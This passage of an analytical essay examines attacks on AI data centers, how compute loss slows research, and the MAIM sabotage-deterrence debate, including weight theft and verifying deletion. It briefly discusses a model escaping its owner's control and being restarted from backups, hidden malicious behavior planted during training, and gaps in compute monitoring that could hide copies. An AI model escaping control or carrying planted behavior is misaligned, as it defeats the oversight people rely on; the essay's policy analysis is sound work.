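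In a reply to critics, Whitfill cited a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which suggests a weight of 0.59 for compute. The table applies this weight to a 60 percent cut in research compute, using three illustrative values of σ.

| Elasticity σ | Pace of research with the same labor | Labor needed to restore the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 61% | 2.3 times as much |
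| 1 (borderline) | 58% | 3.7 times as much |
| 0.5 (complements) | 53% | No amount is enough |

The immediate slowdown is almost the same in all three cases, but the disagreement over elasticity affects how far research can recover. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labor would bring research back to only 68 percent of its old pace.

Critics of strong complementarity reply that the same formula produces absurd results when the change is large. With σ at 0.5, unlimited compute would make research only 2.4 times as fast as today. Someone who had applied such a formula when the only computer was a person with an abacus would have concluded that modern chips could make AI research only a few times faster. Whitfill agrees that σ may not be constant and could start above 1 and later fall below it. The formula's unreliability for large changes is a serious problem for predicting an intelligence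 explosion, in which labor might grow a thousandfold. The formula is more trustworthy for a strike that removes 60 percent of compute, because that is a much smaller change.

AI agents doing research need the same accelerators as the experiments, and the strike has destroyed some of those. The state could double or triple its research labor by taking servers from ordinary customers. That would restore the old pace if σ is 2, but not if it is 1 or less. Whitfill and Wu's data describe human researchers, and nobody has yet measured how well AI agents substitute for compute. AI labor could plausibly recover part of the lost pace, particularly by finding smaller experiments that answer the same questions, but a state shouldn't count on recovering all of it.

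### Russia's setback so far

After the strikes on Yandex, the article that Meduza republished in mid-October warned that Russian AI development could fall back by years. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the head of a Russian internet freedom group in its title and says that most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* was more restrained. It predicted a further setback for Russia, which can't easily replace its Nvidia A100s, but a minimal effect on the global race, because Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China by a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate.

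Events since then look milder. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reported on November 11 that full repairs could take up to six months. The sites hit in October accounted for roughly 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. Their share of AI training capacity was certainly higher, since Yandex's machines included the most powerful and third most powerful of Russia's publicly known supercomputers.

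If Yandex is right that all three are intact, training is set back only by the time they spend switched off, probably between several weeks and half a year. The forecasts of a setback lasting years could still prove correct, but only if the chips are ruined and sanctions block replacements.

Even that outcome would barely change the quality of the models available in Russia. The three supercomputers amount to about 1,200 H100-equivalents, less than a thousandth of Colossus 2. Russian users can already use the best open-weight models, which are only months behind the frontier, whereas Russia's own are years behind. The Kremlin would lose some of its ability to build the "sovereign" AI it wants, which matters for political control and for specialized Russian models. A leading state has more to lose, because no open-weight model is as good as its best model.

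### A scenario for a leading AI state

Suppose a state has 30 million H100-equivalents, about as many as the United States has. Its leading laboratories use 12 million, half for inference and half for research and training, and other companies use the remaining 18 million. An enemy destroys 9 million, or 30 percent of the state's total, all used by the laboratories. In the United States, this would mean destroying at least 11 sites, including the five largest. The weights, an off-site checkpoint and the staff survive.

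The laboratories were also training a new model, with 36 days left in a 90-day run. Moving the run to other sites is assumed to take 30 days, which may be optimistic because Yandex was still installing its much smaller machines 18 days after the first strike. How much the state loses depends on whether it makes other users share the loss of compute. The table uses a borderline elasticity of 1 for the pace of research and assumes that the laboratories divide their compute as before.

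| | No sharing | Everyone loses 30% | Laboratories first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute left for the laboratories | 3 million | 8.4 million | 12 million |
| Compute left for other users | 18 million | 12.6 million | 9 million |
| Quality of the best existing model | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Instances of the laboratories' models | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| Pace of research | 44% | 81% | 100% |
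| Delay of the model in training | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 1 month |

Without sharing, when the country loses 30 percent of its AI compute, its laboratories lose 75 percent of theirs. If the government gives the laboratories priority, they lose only the month it takes to move, and other companies lose half their AI compute. The middle column is probably the most realistic after the first few weeks, since a government would want to protect its laboratories but couldn't easily shut down half of everyone else's services.

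In that case, if chip supply is unharmed, the country regains its old level of compute after 3.4 months. Research is at first a fifth slower than it would have been and recovers as new chips arrive, losing about 2.4 months of progress in total. The model in training is 1.5 months late, and its successors are up to 2.4 months late. If chip supply shrinks in proportion, the country takes 4.6 months to regain its old level of compute and stays 4.6 months behind its original path.

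The estimates of the open-weight lag also roughly indicate the American lead over China, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. If the state in the scenario leads its closest rival by four to eight months, a delay of 1.5 to 2.4 months uses up between a fifth and three-fifths of that lead. If its companies refuse to share, the 4.5-month delay could use up the whole lead.

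## What surviving weights mean for threats to sabotage a rival's AI

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that states can deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Critics soon objected that a sabotaged AI project can recover, and surviving weights are one of the main reasons it can.

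### The argument for MAIM

The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. A state that alone had such AI might build weapons that overwhelm its rivals, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. They could start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. If every state expects this response, none should find it worthwhile to seek dominance.

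The threat is plausible because the hardware is exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, agree that rivals can probably see and sabotage AI projects as long as training needs many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change.

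Governments already threaten AI data centers for other reasons. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, report that Iran threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data center in the United Arab Emirates but did not do so. They also propose measuring a nation's AI power by its total computing capacity and by how many frontier models it has in the latest generation, the last three generations and all generations. A strike on data centers reduces computing capacity but leaves all three model counts unchanged, as long as copies of the weights survive.

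### Delay instead of denial

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and find that MAIM clearly has none of them. For example, a nuclear counterattack is almost certain to do terrible damage, but an attack on an AI project may not stop the project, because its owner can rebuild data centers and move training elsewhere. Yandex's relocation of its supercomputers supports this, though only on a small scale.

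David Abecassis makes a similar argument about the model itself in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they are likely to notice interference and can return to the last good checkpoint. Hardware is also hard to destroy thoroughly from a distance. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed the projects but never stopped them, though he acknowledges the sample is small.

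Delay matters because deterrence can work by denial, where a state gives up because it expects to fail, or by punishment, where it gives up because the attacker will make it suffer even if it succeeds. Abecassis argues that sabotage can't deny a determined state its goal, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which carries a greater risk of escalation. Good backups increase that risk because they make the mildest forms of sabotage less useful. For example, a cyberattack that corrupts a training run does little harm if the owner has a clean checkpoint. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence will depend on missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable.

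Hidden tampering with a model may be harder to undo with backups than the destruction of a cluster. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China could plant hidden malicious behavior in American models during training, or claim to have done so. The weights would survive, but the United States might not trust them for military work. A backup helps only if the owner knows which checkpoint came before the tampering, and a false claim could cast doubt on every checkpoint.

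### Whether the threat deters at all

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a believable threat would work. They argue that a state loses its AI program whether it halts the program or suffers an attack, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid an attack.

Surviving weights strengthen this objection, as a simple calculation shows. Let V be the value of completing the project, q the chance that an attack stops it, L the cost of the destroyed hardware, and W the value of any better model the state trains before the attack and keeps afterward. Compared with halting, the expected gain from continuing is

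(1 − q)·V + q·(W − L)

The threat works only if the state's expected gain from continuing is negative. Suppose the project is worth 100 to the state if it isn't sabotaged (V), sabotage would cause a loss of 20 (L), and the chance of sabotage is 90 percent (q). If the weights are lost, the value that survives (W) is zero and the expected gain is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8, so the state should halt. If weights worth 15 survive, the expected gain is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (15 − 20) = +5.5, so it should continue.

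Rehman and colleagues' argument corresponds to an L near zero. That seems too low, because a state that halts keeps data centers worth billions of dollars and can use them for other work. But surviving weights offset part of what a state loses in an attack.

The attacker also has to be able to carry out the threat. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. To keep American compute below its old level for that long, an attacker would have to destroy 37 percent of it if chip supply shrank in proportion, or 59 percent if supply was unharmed. The five largest sites hold about 16 percent of American compute.

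Delaney considers it 70 percent likely that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave China nearly powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China would cause a delay of six months or more, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM describes what will happen. These estimates are one analyst's judgments, but they show that MAIM can fail at several points even if sabotage works.

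### What MAIM's defenders reply

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is meant only to delay destabilizing projects for some years, until states can agree on limits and check that others respect them. Even a rival that presses ahead must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it also ignores warnings and refuses to negotiate, other states learn something about its intentions. They add that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear retaliation, because MAIM threatens to act before a project succeeds.

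On this view, a delay of a few months has some value even if every file survives. How much depends on what governments do with the time. Two months could matter if negotiations are already under way, but would hardly be enough time to start them.

The defenders' second reply is that they most want to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. Hendrycks gives thousands of AIs doing such research as an example of a red line, a step that would trigger sabotage. He and Khoja expect the process to take months to years, which would give rivals time to see it and act. Delaney makes a related point about China, whose shortage of compute might keep it from competing with the United States even if it had the same models. If so, weights without hardware are worth much less than their cost suggests.

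### Where surviving weights matter most

How much a surviving copy weakens the threat depends on what the attacker fears.

| What the attacker fears | Hardware it needs | What a strike achieves if the weights survive |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Large numbers of accelerators for agents and experiments | Slows it for as long as compute is short |
| A finished model used for hacking or weapon design | One server to a few hundred | Very little |
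| A more capable model still in training | A large cluster, or a smaller one to finish early | A delay, which is less useful late in the run |
| A model that escapes its owner's control | One server for each running copy | Stops it at that site until someone loads it again |

Automated research is the best case for MAIM, although running "thousands of AIs" takes less hardware than the phrase suggests. A server with newer chips can run about 34 agents of Kimi K2.6's size on long tasks, so 5,000 agents need about 150 servers and 2 megawatts. Even if a more advanced model needs ten times as much hardware, it would use about 20 megawatts, compared with 1,246 at Colossus 2. The agents alone could therefore fit in sites that a foreign government might overlook. But their experiments and the training of each new model probably require a large and visible fleet of servers.

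Automation also makes research more sensitive to the loss of hardware, because AI researchers need accelerators too. In the formula given earlier for the pace of research, compute for experiments and AI labor fall together, and the pace falls by the same percentage whatever the elasticity between them. If a strike removes 60 percent of a state's compute and every use loses an equal share, automated research drops to 40 percent of its old pace, while research by humans would drop to 58 percent at an elasticity of 1. At 40 percent of the old pace, a recursion that would have taken 12 months would take 30 if no replacement chips arrived.

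This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument, provided the strike comes early enough. A state can copy each improved model and the code for each better training method. If it loses its chips after six months of automated research, it resumes from a more advanced point than if it had lost them earlier, and the new methods may let it do more with fewer chips.

A finished model with dangerous skills is the worst case for MAIM, because surviving servers can still run the few instances needed for tasks such as breaking into a chosen network. It is less clear whether such a model could justify a war. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single model gives its owner complete dominance. Delaney notes that states can isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks, so even a model that excels at hacking might not remove a rival's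 ability to retaliate. A nuclear-armed rival may therefore be able to tolerate the capability that best survives a strike.

If the attacker fears that the owner will lose control of its model, the owner is in danger too. A strike can shut down the machines running the model, but the owner may restart it from a backup, especially if the owner believes the attacker exaggerated the danger. Preventing a restart requires the owner's agreement.

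### Striking before training ends

Once a laboratory has finished a model and copied it, a strike can no longer take that model away, so an attacker that wants to stop it has to act during training or earlier. Mazarr adds that a state reaching superintelligence before its rivals strike could prevent them from striking at all, which gives each side a reason to hurry its own project and to attack the other's soon.

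When a laboratory stores checkpoints off-site, an attacker does the most damage by striking early in the training run, when it knows least about what the model will be able to do. Suppose the laboratory copies a checkpoint off-site every six hours during a 90-day run. If the attacker strikes on day 85, the laboratory still has a checkpoint that is 94 percent complete, which it can turn into a usable model on a much smaller cluster. A strike on day 20 would leave it with a checkpoint that is only 22 percent complete.

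That knowledge is hard to get at any stage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. According to Abecassis, even developers can't reliably predict a new model's skills, and later training can extend them in unforeseen ways. Rehman and colleagues fear that the two sides, nervously watching each other, would end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

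*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, sets out variables that shape the pressure for a preventive strike. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), discussing the study in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, writes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. A government that doesn't expect a model to change the balance of power has little reason to attack a data center, whether or not copies of the model exist.

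Abecassis would set the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. At that stage the dangerous model doesn't exist yet, so an attack can't leave its weights behind. Chip factories and data centers are also easier to monitor than a model's abilities. But states would also give up or postpone many useful applications of AI.

### Dispersing copies

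The owner's simplest response to a threat is to send copies of the weights elsewhere before an attack. This costs little and is almost impossible for outsiders to see, unlike the construction of a bunker, which a rival can photograph and protest about. Attackers should therefore assume that a well-run laboratory has off-site copies and that a strike would destroy only hardware.

Some analysts recommend more resilience of this kind. Mazarr proposes that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure while promising not to attack China's. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. They compare this with the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

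A model of first strikes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain the comparison. A nuclear first strike pays only if the gain from success exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)·D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike leaves the victim unable to retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is a loss the attacker incurs either way. With I at 1 and D at 50, the required gain is 6.7 if π is 90 percent and 52 if π is 50 percent. According to the paper, the threat of retaliation does not restrain the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the winner would dominate everyone else. But before anyone wins that race, a state with surviving weights and a few servers could retaliate with cyberattacks, which lowers π. This matters more for states without nuclear weapons, since the United States and China can retaliate in any case.

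MAIM's supporters want projects to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI development in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and have milder options than missiles. Barnett and Scher describe the security this requires as strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage one another. Backups make this balance harder to keep, because governments could agree not to have them but couldn't check that others had complied.

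### Stealing the weights instead

A state that fears falling behind may gain more from copying a rival's model than from destroying its data center. Theft can remain secret, kills nobody, and gives the thief something useful. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model. If it could keep doing so, the United States might never gain a large enough lead for China to see sabotage as necessary. In the comments on their article, a reader defending MAIM called theft a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the capability gap between states.

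Stealing a rival's weights narrows the gap in model quality but not in the number of instances each side can run. By the estimates used earlier, if both countries ran the same model on the same share of their compute, China could run between a seventh and an eighth as many instances as the United States. That would be plenty for hacking or weapon design, but it would put China at a serious disadvantage in automated research. The thief also falls behind again each time its rival trains a better model, so one theft isn't enough to keep up.

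Stealing a rival's model weights doesn't help a state that mainly fears loss of control, since the theft leaves the original model running and puts a second copy in use.

Protecting weights better against theft could make strikes more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. But leaving weights exposed would be a poor way to reassure such a country, because criminals and terrorists could steal them too. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that American agencies agree on guidelines for securing weights and test those guidelines in a government facility.

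### Proving that weights are gone

A state that agrees to give up a dangerous model could surrender every accelerator in the training cluster, or crush them in front of inspectors, without giving any evidence that the weights are gone. Inspectors can account for plutonium by weighing it, but copying a file uses up no material they could measure, and the copy could fit on a portable disk, which can hold one or two terabytes.

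*The Closing Window* (2026) calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Training creates many copies of the weights across many chips. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole run might not be enough to prove deletion, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct weights from a chip's physical emissions (a side-channel attack). The developer is best placed to do this because it has the machines.

A state can't prove that it has deleted its model, which weakens threats as well as treaties. Its rival may keep threatening to attack even after the model is gone, so the state has less reason to delete it in the first place.

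Most proposals for solving the problem have to be in place before training begins. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the weights at a few sites from the start, such as the data center that trains the model. Outsiders would need to be able to confirm that even the owner's staff couldn't remove a copy. Security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to develop. The plan also limits backups, since each extra copy adds another place for inspectors to watch.

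Encryption might let a state keep more copies of a model and still be able to delete it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed design called FlexHEG, in which a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and encrypts the data that leaves it. If someone breaks in, the device wipes its secrets and can permanently blow its fuses. In principle, the state could delete the model by destroying the keys, which would make every encrypted copy useless wherever it was. This would work only if the weights had never left the enclosures unencrypted, and a successful side-channel attack would defeat it.

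Another approach is to monitor the machines that could run a hidden copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how chips could help a state account for its computing:

1. Each chip produces signed certificates of the work it does.
2. Inspectors establish how many chips the state has and how long they have been running, which gives the total compute used.
3. The state discloses its certificates, and any shortfall from the total points to hidden work.

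A related idea, offline licensing, would restrict a chip that doesn't receive confirmation within a set time that inspectors have its certificates.

According to *The Closing Window*, the minimum response once a catastrophically dangerous model exists is to monitor the developer's inference and watch for weights leaving its premises, and even this may not be enough. Monitoring is difficult because inspectors must cover every machine able to run the model. Even if they could account for 99.9 percent of China's roughly 4 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 4,000 would fill 500 servers, each able to run a one-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. That is probably too little hardware for a research fleet that could catch up with the frontier, but far more than a hacking campaign needs.
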